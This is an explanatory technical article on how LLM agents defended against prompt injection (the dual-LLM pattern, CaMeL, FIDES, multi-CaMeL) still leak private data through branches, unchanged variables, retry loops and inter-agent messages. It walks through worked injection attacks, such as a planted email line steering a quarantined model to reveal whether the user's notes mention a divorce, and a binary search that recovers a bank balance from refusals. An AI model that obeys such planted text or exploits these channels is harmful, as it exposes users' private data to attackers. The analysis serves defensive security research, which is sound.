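# Side channels in LLM agents defended against prompt injection

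## How agents are defended against prompt injection, and what a side channel is

A side channel in an LLM agent is an observable effect of the agent's work that reveals private data even though no message contains that data. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses or carries out actions for a user, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or sending an email. Agents read text written by strangers, and an attacker can plant instructions in it. Since 2023, researchers have designed defences that stop such instructions from steering the agent, or stop private data from leaving in its messages. But an outsider can often still see which page the agent opens, how many requests it makes and when, and whether an expected reply arrives, and any of these can depend on private data.

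### The agent loop and prompt injection

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes a set of functions, or tools, in the prompt, and a surrounding program scans the model's output for requests to run them, known as tool calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting cycle, the agent loop. The program sends the model the conversation so far. If the output contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model writes a final answer. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, mentions his own implementation of the loop in a few dozen lines of Python.

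Suppose a user looking for a flat has an assistant that can read her email, look up her bank balance and send messages. She asks it for a summary of an email from a stranger advertising a flat. Below his description of the flat, the stranger has added a line telling the assistant to look up her balance and email it to him. The model requests the email, and the program pastes the full text into the conversation, right after the user's request. On the next turn, the model may treat the added line as another instruction and request the balance, then request an email containing it. The program would run both calls.

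This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker plants text in content the agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) traces the problem to combining trusted and untrusted text in a single stream of tokens, the units of text a model processes. No known method makes a model reliably obey one part of that stream and ignore instructions in another. The attacker can also get the balance without an outgoing email, by using an image whose web address contains it. Displaying the image sends that address to the attacker's server.

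Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, or scan incoming text for them. Both reduce the number of successful attacks but guarantee nothing, and Willison objects that an attacker will look for the one per cent that gets through. Work by Nasr and colleagues, cited in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), supports his objection. In that work, adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The more ambitious designs therefore assume that a model will sometimes obey the attacker, and restrict what the surrounding program lets the model do.

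### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. The planner takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and returns values, but cannot call tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them and keeps untrusted text in variables.

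When the flat-hunter asks for a summary, the planner first requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only that name. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the real text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and tells the planner only that the step is complete. Finally, the planner asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. The stranger's added line reaches the quarantined model, but that model can't look up a balance or send anything. The line can still corrupt the summary, and Willison warns that a corrupted summary might persuade the user to copy private text to a website herself.

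A design of this kind is a control-flow defence, which keeps untrusted content from choosing the agent's actions. Willison allows output from the quarantined model to reach the planner only when that model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can then verify that the answer is one of them before passing it on. He called his own idea "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and one programming mistake that lets raw text through undoes the protection.

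The pattern also leaves the arguments of a call exposed. A user might ask the agent to send their balance to their accountant, whose address is somewhere in their recent mail. The planner writes a sensible plan, and the quarantined model searches the mail for the address. A line planted in a stranger's email makes the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead. The agent then makes exactly the calls the planner intended, but sends the balance to the wrong person. Willison credits the Google DeepMind paper on CaMeL, a defence that builds on his pattern, with discovering this gap.

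### Labels, and the check before a call

A data-flow defence attaches a label to each value and checks the labels before a tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme. An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks it as public or secret or, in a finer version, lists the people who may read it.

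A value that comes from several others takes the join of their labels, the least restrictive label that respects all of them. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted. The join of two lists of readers is their intersection. For example, if the user, her partner and her accountant may read the balance, and the user, her accountant and her landlord may read a letter, then only the user and her accountant may read a text that draws on both.

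Kolluri and colleagues use two policies on these labels. *Trusted action* allows a call only if the decision to make it was based on trusted data, and it can also require sensitive arguments, such as the recipient, to come from trusted data. *Permitted flow* allows a call to send data out only if every recipient may read that data. The email meant for the accountant but diverted to a stranger violates both policies, because the address came from the untrusted mailbox and the stranger may not read the balance. The defence therefore refuses the call. Permitted flow alone would not stop planted text from provoking calls, as Costa and colleagues point out, but it does ensure that those calls send only data their recipients may read.

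CaMeL and FIDES (Costa and colleagues) combine labels with the split between planner and quarantined model. Nobody can trace exactly which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the cautious rule is to give the answer the join of the labels on everything in the prompt. Under this rule, a single untrusted email in the planner's conversation would mark every later call as untrusted. Hiding the email in a variable keeps the planner's own label trusted.

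The cautious rule has a drawback that researchers knew about long before agents. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe label creep, in which labels become stricter as a computation proceeds, until the results are labelled too strictly for their intended use. In agents, *Sightline* (2026) counts a label as creep when a call picks it up from an input that never flowed into that call. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from label-based defences at up to 30 per cent of task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. They object that earlier evaluations made the defended agent finish without any human approval but ran the undefended one as though a human had approved everything. The objection is fair, but relying on approvals has drawbacks too, as Willison expects users to click "OK" as fast as they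 can.

### What labels on values do not catch

Labels follow values, so they are good at catching an explicit flow, in which a program copies or computes a secret value into something it sends. In an implicit flow, the secret determines which action happens, and the action reveals the secret without containing it. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a program that sets a public variable to 0 if a secret number is even and to 1 if it is odd. Although both constants were already in the program, the public variable ends up equal to the last binary digit of the secret.

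An agent can do the same thing while behaving perfectly well. Say the stranger wants to know whether the user can pay the deposit. She gives the assistant his address and asks it to answer "1" if her balance covers the sum in his email and "0" if it does not. The planner might write:

```
mail    = read_email(sender=stranger)
deposit = ask_quarantined("Which deposit does this ask for?", mail)
balance = get_balance()
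if balance >= deposit:
    send_email(to=stranger, body="1")
else:
    send_email(to=stranger, body="0")
```

No planted instruction influenced this program, because the planner wrote it before any model read the email. The recipient's address comes from the user, and the two message bodies are public, trusted constants, so a check that looks only at the call's arguments would allow either message. Yet the stranger who receives the message learns one bit about the balance, because he gets "1" if it is at least the sum he named and "0" if it is lower.

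Dropping the `else` branch would not help, because silence would then mean "0". Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, discuss such a program, which sends an email only if a bank balance exceeds a threshold. A defence that works while the program runs has difficulty with absent actions. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that if the condition is false, the guarded statement never executes, so no check examines it, and the observer learns the secret from the fact that nothing changed. The defence could treat everything after the comparison as secret, whichever way the comparison came out, but that would fully bring back label creep.

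The property that excludes explicit and implicit flows alike is noninterference: what an observer sees does not depend on the secrets. The observer is the attacker in its role of watching the agent, defined by what it can see. Write *O*(*a*, *s*) for its view when the attacker supplies the input *a* and the secrets are *s*. Noninterference requires

*O*(*a*, *s*₁) = *O*(*a*, *s*₂) for every input *a* and all secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂.

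Two runs are enough to refute it. The email is the same in both, with a deposit of 1,000 pounds, but the balance is 900 pounds in one run and 1,100 in the other. The stranger receives "0" in the first and "1" in the second. A language model picks its words partly at random, so for agents Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of what the observer sees. The definition is hard to enforce because it concerns pairs of runs, and a monitor only ever watches one.

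Few useful agents satisfy noninterference. The flat-hunter wanted the stranger to get an answer, but the answer still violates noninterference. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that tells people who ask for a meeting when its owner is free. Costa and colleagues call the property too restrictive for agents, because in practice it would forbid almost any publicly visible call after the agent has read something secret. Agent designers therefore settle for weaker guarantees, which leave room for side channels.

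### Side channels and covert channels

The problem is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a service program and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program could encode data in the customer's bill, which the owner also sees. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for the second kind of channel, which was not intended to transfer information at all.

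Later papers distinguish covert channels from side channels by whether the sender intends to communicate. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) uses "covert channel" in the narrow sense, for a channel between two colluding parties, one of which sends on purpose to the other. In a side channel, the sender is a victim that unintentionally leaks information through its normal operation. The same physical effect can serve as either kind of channel. *Seeds of SEED* (2021) gives the example of a processor's power state, which reveals that a user is busy to anyone measuring the power supply. A malicious program can also switch the processor between working and sleeping to transmit ones and zeros.

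Agents don't fit neatly into this division between side channels and covert channels. The flat-hunter's assistant is not the stranger's accomplice, since it answers honestly on its user's behalf. But the stranger named the deposit, so he chose the question that the answer encodes. In other attacks, the attacker's planted text takes over the quarantined model, so that one component of the victim works for the attacker. Processor security has similar mixed cases. In the Spectre attack, as Ge and colleagues note, the adversary uses a covert channel to get information out of code fragments that the processor executes speculatively, before determining whether they should run. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioral covert channel" even when an unsuspecting agent merely picks the link that suits its task, which is a side channel by the narrow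 definition.

According to *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016), a sender and receiver who collude can make better use of a mechanism, so the capacity of a covert channel is an upper bound for a side channel through the same mechanism. An upper bound calculated for a fully cooperative sender therefore also holds for an agent that the attacker only partly influences.

### How much a channel carries

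A single yes or no, "it leaks" or "it does not", puts the stranger's one bit on a level with the theft of the whole bank statement. Researchers on quantitative information flow, a line of work that *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) mentions among its antecedents, measure the amount instead. If the observer sees one of *k* equally likely outcomes, and each corresponds to a different secret, it learns

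log₂ *k* bits.

The reply "1" or "0" has *k* = 2 and carries one bit. Suppose the stranger's web page instead offers four links, for people who are moving because of a job, a divorce, an illness or a course of study, and the assistant opens the one that matches its user. Then *k* = 4, and that single request gives the stranger two bits, enough to identify which of the four reasons applies. Each doubling of the number of links adds one bit.

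The formula gives the channel's capacity, which is the greatest number of bits that one use can carry. A use carries fewer bits when one answer is much more likely than the others. If the stranger asks about a deposit so small that 99 users in 100 could pay it, the answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because he could have guessed it. Noise, such as an agent sometimes opening the wrong link, also reduces the number of bits.

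A defender can also limit a channel's capacity without closing it. In Lampson's full remedy, masking, the customer decides in advance everything that goes into the bill or the system load, and the operating system keeps to this even if it must slow the program down or make pointless disk accesses. Since masking can use a lot of resources, he suggested limiting the capacity instead for customers who can accept some leakage. Restricting the form of the bill, for example, would reduce that leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Willison's fixed categories similarly limit how much information can pass in the opposite direction, from a stranger's text to the planner.

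### Control, observation and repetition

How dangerous a channel is depends on its capacity per use, but also on what the attacker controls, what they observe, and how often they can repeat the attack.

The stranger can choose which fact the channel reveals because the program takes the sum from his email. He can test whether the user has any amount he likes, and he does not need to influence which tools the program calls. If the user had fixed the sum at 1,000 pounds herself, he would have learned only whether she has that much.

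What an attacker can observe depends on its position. The stranger sees the emails that reach him. If he also runs the web page that the agent visits, he sees each request and when it arrives. An eavesdropper on the network may see only the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. Refusals can also leak information. If a defence blocks a reply because of the balance, and the stranger notices that no reply came, he learns something about the balance. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that a system protects confidential data only relative to a model of what attackers can observe. Their example is the smart card, which draws its power from a terminal it cannot trust, so a program that is secure in theory may leak data through the power it uses.

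An attacker who uses a channel with *k* outcomes *n* times learns at most *n* log₂ *k* bits, and a patient one can come close to that. Suppose the stranger knows that the balance is a whole number of pounds between 0 and 65,535. He asks for a deposit of 32,768. If the answer is "1", he next asks for 49,152, and otherwise for 16,384. Each reply halves the remaining range, so sixteen replies give him the exact balance. According to Garby and colleagues, most information-flow defences tolerate a leak of one bit per run, and the breach becomes serious when an attacker can rerun the agent freely and collect the secret one bit at a time. Random variation in the agent's behaviour gives little protection against such an attacker, who can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer.

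## How CaMeL leaks through branches and repeated failures

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM pattern with labels on data. A planner turns the user's request into a program, a quarantined model reads untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the program, labels its values and checks each tool call. The attacker cannot add a call to the program, and the checks block calls that would send secret data to anyone not allowed to read it. But a program can still leak a secret if the secret determines which of two harmless messages it chooses, causes it to leave a variable unchanged, or makes it fail and start again. Dongol proved that the choice of message leaks, and Garby and colleagues described the leaks through unchanged variables and failed runs.

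### From a request to a checked program

Suppose the flat-hunter writes: "Tell whoever sent my last email that I'll come on Friday." The planner reads this sentence but none of her mail. It might write:

```
mail    = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Which address should a reply go to?",
                          mail, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="I will come on Friday.")
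```

The language is a restricted version of Python. Willison reports that the designers chose Python because language models write it well. The quarantined model must return a value of the stated type, here an email address. The interpreter parses the program into a syntax tree and evaluates it node by node, so it can record which values each new value came from. CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, hold a value's source and the people who may read it.

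Each tool has a policy. In Willison's account of a similar program, the policy for reading the last email always allows the call, while the policy for sending one requires a trusted recipient. Here `address` came from an untrusted email. If it matches an address already trusted under the user's policies, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise, it can ask the user for approval. This check stops a planted line from swapping the address, which the plain dual-LLM pattern allowed.

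Separating the planner from the quarantined model can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so it can be a small model running on the user's own machine. The company that runs the planner then receives the user's request but not the contents of the mailbox. However, someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

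*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection of the agent's actions control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if it keeps to a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as its tool descriptions. According to the paper, CaMeL has this property. Untrusted data can still decide which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one.

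CaMeL has no comparable theorem about the data that its programs reveal. Garby and colleagues report that its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. They also found the labelling rules hard to audit because the Python implementation is in effect their only definition. In one case they report, inserting an untrusted value into a string literal made the value trusted. A bug like that can be fixed locally, but the leaks through branches and failures come from what the labels cover and take more work to close.

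### A branch on a corrupted answer

Dongol starts with simpler agents before explaining the leak. Suppose the flat-hunter keeps private notes about her move, and the stranger has sent her an email. The plan gives both texts to the quarantined model, asks for a reply and sends it to the stranger. The reply should depend only on the email, but an instruction planted there can make the model copy the notes into the reply, and an agent without labels then sends them.

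Labels prevent this because the answer inherits the notes' secret label, so the check blocks it from being sent to the stranger. The check also blocks the legitimate reply, because the label is the same whatever the answer contains.

In the case that Dongol names Tagged Branch, the plan does not send the answer. It only uses the answer to choose between two fixed messages. For the flat-hunter, who wants the stranger to know whether his viewing offer has arrived, the plan might read:

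```
notes  = read_notes()                     # secret
mail   = read_email(sender=stranger)      # public
answer = ask_quarantined("Does he offer a viewing this week?",
                         notes, mail)     # secret
if answer == "yes":
    send_email(to=stranger, body="1")
else:
    send_email(to=stranger, body="0")
```

The stranger adds a line to his email telling the quarantined model to answer "yes" if the notes mention a divorce and "no" if they do not, and the model obeys. The interpreter labels the answer secret, compares it with "yes" and selects one of the two calls. Before making the call, it checks the recipient, which the user chose, and the message body, "1" or "0", which the planner wrote before anyone read the email. Neither is secret, so the call goes through without a request for her approval, and the stranger learns whether she is divorcing.

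Given the same email but different notes, a model that ignored the planted text would have sent the same digit both times, so the whole leak comes from the injection. Dongol proved this in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, by comparing the attacked agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys planted text.

This is worse than a plan that compares the user's balance with a deposit named in an email, where the stranger could choose only the sum. Here he can ask any yes-or-no question, in ordinary language, about anything in the quarantined model's prompt, though he still gets only one bit per run. A plan that sends one email for each item in a list written by the quarantined model can leak more, because the number of emails also conveys information. A list of zero to seven items has eight possible lengths, so its length can convey three bits.

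### NORMAL and STRICT modes

CaMeL can label values in two ways. In NORMAL mode, which Dongol's Tagged Branch represents, a value is secret if it was derived from secret data. In STRICT mode, a value also takes the labels of the conditions that control it. The constants "1" and "0" in the program above would then be secret, since the interpreter reaches them only after testing a secret answer. The check would block both emails, so the stranger would receive nothing, whatever the notes contained.

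Dongol writes that STRICT mode is designed to close this channel, but his proofs do not cover STRICT mode, and he leaves it to future work. The reasoning for this one program is short and convincing. A general claim about STRICT mode is harder to establish because it would have to hold for every program the planner might write.

In the example, the drawback is that the stranger never hears whether his offer arrived, even when he planted nothing. The flat-hunter could approve the email by hand, but the approval request would show her only the message "1", with no sign that it depends on her notes. CaMeL already loses tasks to refusals. In reruns by Garby and colleagues, switching on its policy checks roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

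### A variable that stays the same

Garby and colleagues start with a program that emails an attacker if a bank balance exceeds a threshold. They say CaMeL refuses to send that email because it tracks a program-counter label, which combines the labels of all the conditions that led to the current line. A call inside a branch on the balance therefore runs under a secret label. This rule corresponds to Dongol's description of STRICT mode.

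A branch does not have to contain the call, however. It can change a variable that a later line tests. Suppose the deposit is 1,000 pounds, and consider this program:

```
short   = True
can_pay = True
if balance >= 1000:
    short = False
if short:
    can_pay = False
if can_pay:
    send_email(to=stranger, body="1")
```

The variable `short` means "short of money". The program starts with the contradictory assumptions that she is short and that she can pay, then corrects one of them. Each table cell gives the value and label after the line has run.

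| Line | Balance 1,100 | Balance 900 |
|---|---|---|
| `short = True` | `short` is True, public | `short` is True, public |
| `can_pay = True` | `can_pay` is True, public | `can_pay` is True, public |
| `if balance >= 1000: short = False` | The branch runs under a secret condition: `short` becomes False, secret | The branch does not run: `short` stays True, public |
| `if short: can_pay = False` | The branch does not run: `can_pay` stays True, public | The branch runs under a public condition: `can_pay` becomes False, public |
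| `if can_pay: send_email(...)` | The condition is true and public, so the email goes out | The condition is false, so there is no email |

At the end of both runs, `can_pay` is public, and its value is the answer to the secret question. The interpreter applied its rule correctly at every line it executed, but in the run with 1,100 pounds, the assignment that should have made `can_pay` secret never ran.

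The problem behind CaMeL's leak is old. Fenton described it in 1974, and Denning rewrote it as conventional program code in 1976. Garby and colleagues credit both, and add that other researchers rediscovered it decades later. People who study information flow have long had names and remedies for it.

The double correction looks contrived, and a planner would hardly write it by chance. But a single variable is enough if silence can serve as one of the two answers. Take the request "Tell him I'd like to see the flat, unless I have less than 1,000 pounds":

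```
interested = True
if balance < 1000:
    interested = False
if interested:
    send_email(to=stranger, body="I would like to see the flat.")
```

If the balance is 1,100 pounds, the assignment never runs, `interested` stays public, and the email goes out. If it is 900 pounds, `interested` becomes False and secret, so the last branch does not run and there is no call to refuse. The stranger can tell the two cases apart by whether he gets an email. If the planner had put the call directly under `if balance >= 1000`, the interpreter would have refused it. The two programs do the same thing, and setting a default and then handling the exception is a common way to write code, so a planner could produce the leaking version by accident.

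The longer version is the more dangerous of the two if somebody gets it into a plan, because its result is public in both cases and no refusal ends the run. Twenty copies, one for each binary digit of the balance, would leave twenty public variables that together encode any whole number of pounds up to 1,048,575. The plan could then put the full balance into a single message.

The standard remedy is a check called no-high-upgrade, which Austin and Flanagan introduced. Garby and colleagues say CaMeL omits it. The check stops the run when a branch on a secret condition is about to change a public variable. In the program with two variables, the run with 1,100 pounds would stop at `short = False`, before any email. The stop itself still leaks up to one bit, by Garby and colleagues' count, but the run can't go on to leak the next digit. LLMBDA, the small programming language they propose instead,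 includes this check and comes with a machine-checked proof.

Another possible remedy uses the fact that CaMeL's interpreter has the whole syntax tree before it starts. It could scan a branch that it is about to skip and raise the label of every variable assigned there. `can_pay` and `interested` would then be secret whatever the result of the comparison. The drawback is label creep, because the polite message about seeing the flat would need the user's approval even though she explicitly asked for it.

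### Using failures as answers

All of these remedies end in a refusal or a stopped run, and whether that happens can depend on a secret. Programs written by a language model also fail because of ordinary mistakes, such as a misspelt variable, so CaMeL runs the planner in a loop. When a program fails, the planner uses the error message to write another. Garby and colleagues point out that this loop is ordinary Python outside the interpreter. Each new attempt starts without secret labels, even though it depends on what happened in the previous one.

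Consider an attempt that consists of one line:

```
if balance >= 500000: send_email(to=stranger, body="x")
```

If the interpreter tracks conditions, it refuses the email when the balance is at least half a million pounds. Otherwise the line does nothing and the attempt succeeds. The stranger receives no email in either case. But the loop around the interpreter now has the answer to a question about the balance, in the form of an ordinary true or false with no label on it. (In NORMAL mode the line would have to put the balance itself into the message to bring about the refusal.)

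Code outside the interpreter could repeat the question with a different number each time:

```
low, high = 0, 1000000
while high - low > 1:
    middle = (low + high) // 2
    if blocked(f"if balance >= {middle}: send_email(to=stranger, body='x')"):
        low = middle
    else:
        high = middle
```

Here `blocked` runs a program under CaMeL and returns whether a policy stopped it. This is the same halving search that the stranger could carry out by naming deposits, with refusals in place of replies: a refusal means that the balance is at least `middle`. Every attempt halves the number of candidates, and because

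2¹⁹ = 524,288 < 1,000,000 ≤ 2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

nineteen answers may not be enough to single out one of a million balances, but twenty always are. At the end `low` contains the exact balance without a label, and a further attempt could include it as a constant in an email. The interpreter would treat that constant like any other text the planner had written.

Garby and colleagues object to this unrestricted repetition rather than to the single bit. Capping the number of attempts offers limited protection, since ten attempts would still narrow a million possible balances to at most 977.

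The attack is weaker than the arithmetic suggests because someone has to steer the search. In a normal run, only the planner rewrites the program, and its goal is a working program, so it has no reason to conduct a search. The attacker cannot instruct the planner unless the attacker's text reaches it, most likely through an error message that quotes the value that caused the error. CaMeL censors error messages for this reason. Censorship can remove the attacker's words, but the planner still has to know that the attempt failed, and Garby and colleagues note that the method comes with no formal guarantee. Twenty bits is best read as what a corrupted or malicious planner could extract, whereas an honest planner would leak an occasional bit.

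Even those stray bits can reach the company that runs the planner. It otherwise receives only the user's request, but it learns from each retry that something went wrong while the program was handling her data. If a program emails the stranger and then fails, the next attempt may email him again, and he can infer from the duplicate that a later step failed. Garby and colleagues warn that runs that get stuck halfway can repeat side effects like this. An attacker who can see the refusal itself poses a separate problem.

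The obvious fix is to track labels through the retry loop too, so that when a secret causes a failure, the next attempt is also labeled secret. This is sound, but after one such failure the final plan carries the label and can no longer email the stranger. Garby and colleagues avoid this in their own agent by letting the planner make its mistakes on artificial data before the program accesses the real account.

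### How a branch gets into a plan the attacker cannot write

The stranger cannot write any of these programs himself. In Dongol's model of the dual-LLM pattern, an injection can only corrupt an answer, not add a call. Tagged Branch therefore works only if the user's own request produces a branch and at least one side of it does something the stranger can observe.

Many ordinary requests include a condition. People ask an assistant to accept an invitation if they are free, to answer only if the rent is within their budget, or to forward a reference if the landlord asks for one. Dongol's other test cases include an assistant that sends out a calendar only if an email is a meeting request.

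The secret also has to influence the condition. No attack is needed for this when the plan compares the secret directly, as in the examples with the balance. Otherwise the attacker has to corrupt an answer from the quarantined model, which only works if the secret and the attacker's text are in the same prompt. In Dongol's model, a corrupted answer can depend on everything the query passes to the quarantined model, but not on any other user data.

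This suggests leaving private data out of questions that don't need it. In the Tagged Branch example, the planner could have asked whether the email offers a viewing without including the notes. The planted line about a divorce could not then have made the answer depend on the notes, the answer would have been public, and even STRICT mode would have allowed the reply. This precaution fails for questions that need both texts, such as whether the flat matches what she wrote in her notes.

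Some requests let untrusted data control far more than one branch. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with policy checks off, the planner wrote a loop that went through the instructions and had a case for each tool. The planner finished this program before any model read the file, so untrusted text added no code to it. But the program already contained every action an attacker could want, and the file's contents determined which ones ran. An injected attack succeeded in two runs, the only successes among 340 completed runs in a category of attacks that need tools or file reads that an ordinary plan for the user's task would not contain.

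With the checks on, CaMeL stopped every attack in those reruns. AgentDojo, as Dongol notes, measures how often agents follow injected instructions, so this result is no evidence against the leaks described here. Its score would not reflect an attacker who reads one bit from the choice between two permitted emails. Dongol describes his cases as litmus tests, and the programs of Garby and colleagues are also constructed examples. Both show that a leaking program can pass CaMeL's rules, but not how often a planner writes one for a real user.

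### When one agent gives orders to another

The attacker can't write the plan as long as the planner reads only trusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether this assumption holds when CaMeL agents work together. In the systems they studied, a parent agent calls other agents as tools, and each child agent treats the parent's message as its user's request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send notifications by email or Slack. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants on Slack. In the database they planted an instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside address. The planted text did not change the plans of the coordinating agent or the database agent. But the coordinating agent then put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its message to the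 notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program with an additional call, which emailed the data to the outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

This removes the main obstacle to exploiting side channels. An attacker whose text reaches a planner can request any program, including one with two contradictory variables or one that probes the balance. The data also loses its labels. In the simplified programs that Peters-Gill and colleagues print, the notification agent's planner has written the applicants' names and experience into the message as a constant. If an interpreter treats the constants in a plan as public, as in Tagged Branch, it has no label on which to refuse the email. The balance loses its label in the same way when the retry loop turns it into a constant in a new program.

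Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives the parent two channels to the child. One carries instructions in plain language, and the child's planner reads only those. The other carries values that came from untrusted data, which stay in variables and keep their security information. On a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues extended to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The difference between 0.2 and 0.0 is too small to be strong evidence for multi-CaMeL. The worked attack on three agents is better evidence, as is the theoretical result that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask of the agents, every system of more than one agent with an untrusted source violates control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each agent has it individually. Multi-CaMeL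 completes fewer tasks, though the loss is modest with the strongest models.

Multi-CaMeL closes a channel between agents, but that doesn't mean it closes the channels inside them. The experiments ran without security policies, so their attack rates don't measure how well the labels work. Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition of control-flow integrity also allows untrusted data to choose among the branches of a fixed plan, which is all that Tagged Branch requires. A coordinating agent would satisfy the definition if it called the email agent for one quarantined answer and the Slack agent for another, but anyone who could observe which agent acted would learn the answer.

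## FIDES and the flows it leaves untracked

FIDES, which Microsoft published in 2025, also labels data and checks every tool call, but its planner does not write a program in advance. It chooses each call after seeing the result of the last, so it can handle requests that can't be planned without first looking at the data. This flexibility brings back the branch leak in a form that is harder to spot. CaMeL's interpreter can label what depends on a branch because the branch is a line of code, whereas a branch in FIDES is a choice by the planner's model and shows only in which call comes next. Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, say in their paper that they deliberately left such choices untracked.

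### One request, call by call

Tools in FIDES attach integrity and confidentiality labels to their results, either to the whole result or to each field, so an email can have a trusted date and an untrusted body. The planner's conversation also has a label, which is the join of the labels on everything in it. The conversation starts as trusted and public because it contains only the user's request and the developer's instructions.

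FIDES compares the labels on each new result with the conversation's. If a field would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The other fields stay readable, whereas a simpler planner of this type hides every result. The planner can pass a hidden value on by name, or use `query_llm` to ask a quarantined model a question about it. In that case, the planner specifies the answer's type and receives the answer in a new variable. The planner can also read the hidden value with `inspect`, and the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

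Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read her last three emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, to create the calendar event. The planner makes these calls one at a time:

```
read_emails(number=3)                          -> #read_emails_0
query_llm("Is there a meeting request?",
          #read_emails_0, output=bool)         -> #query_llm_0
inspect(#query_llm_0)                          -> true
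query_llm("Extract the event details",
          #read_emails_0, output=details)      -> #query_llm_1
set_event(#query_llm_1)
```

The emails are untrusted, so they go into a variable. The quarantined model reads them and may follow an instruction planted there, but constrained decoding, which lets a model generate only text that fits the requested type, limits its answer to true or false. The planner reads the answer, which indicates that there is a request. It then has the details extracted and passes them to the calendar without reading them.

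Before the last call, FIDES replaces the variable's name with its contents and applies the policy. The policy can treat the decision to call a tool and the arguments of the call separately. For a message, it can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept text that draws on a web search. Strictly speaking, the decision to create the event is untrusted, because the planner has read a Boolean value that came from strangers' emails. A policy that requires a fully trusted decision would therefore block the event. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy for such small answers, because they consider one Boolean value unlikely to hijack a planner.

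### What the attacker sees and what the guarantee covers

In the FIDES threat model, the user's messages, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The attacker cannot read the agent's exchanges with its models, but can tamper with the untrusted sources that tools read and may observe tool calls, their arguments and their effects. Even a public web search can have a visible effect, because it may show up in a website's visitor statistics.

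The confidentiality guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Take two sets of stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that agree on everything public, and let the agent run on *d*₁. Let *g* stand for the combined effect of the steps it took on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires

*g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂),

where =ₗ means that the two results agree on everything public. In other words, if someone repeated exactly the same steps with different secrets, the observer would see no difference. Suppose the agent shares the flat-hunter's bank statement with the stranger. Repeating that step with a different statement would put a different text in his inbox, so the run violates explicit secrecy.

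Under noninterference, the agent would run again on *d*₂ and choose its steps anew. Explicit secrecy keeps the steps fixed, so it does not capture changes in the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues note that, as a result, an attacker who sees the sequence of calls may infer limited information from the agent's decisions. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network packets.

The difference matters as soon as private data determines the next call. Suppose the stranger has invited the flat-hunter to two viewings, one of an expensive flat on Thursday and one of a cheaper flat on Friday. She asks her assistant to accept Thursday's if she has at least 1,000 pounds in the bank, and Friday's otherwise:

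```
find_invitation(stranger, "Thursday")  -> #thu       untrusted, public
find_invitation(stranger, "Friday")    -> #fri       untrusted, public
get_balance()                          -> #balance   trusted, secret
inspect(#balance)                      -> conversation: trusted, secret
accept(#thu)   or   accept(#fri)
```

FIDES labels the last call correctly. The decision is trusted and secret, because the planner made it after reading the balance. The argument is untrusted and public, because the stranger wrote the invitation. The policy of trusted action, as Kolluri and colleagues define it, requires the decision to be trusted but allows it any level of secrecy. The policy would also have to accept an untrusted invitation as an argument, as it accepts untrusted message text. Permitted flow requires that the stranger be allowed to read the argument, and he is. Neither rule checks the secrecy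 of the decision against who can see the call, so the stranger learns whether she has 1,000 pounds. The run still satisfies explicit secrecy, because accepting Thursday's invitation would look the same whatever the balance.

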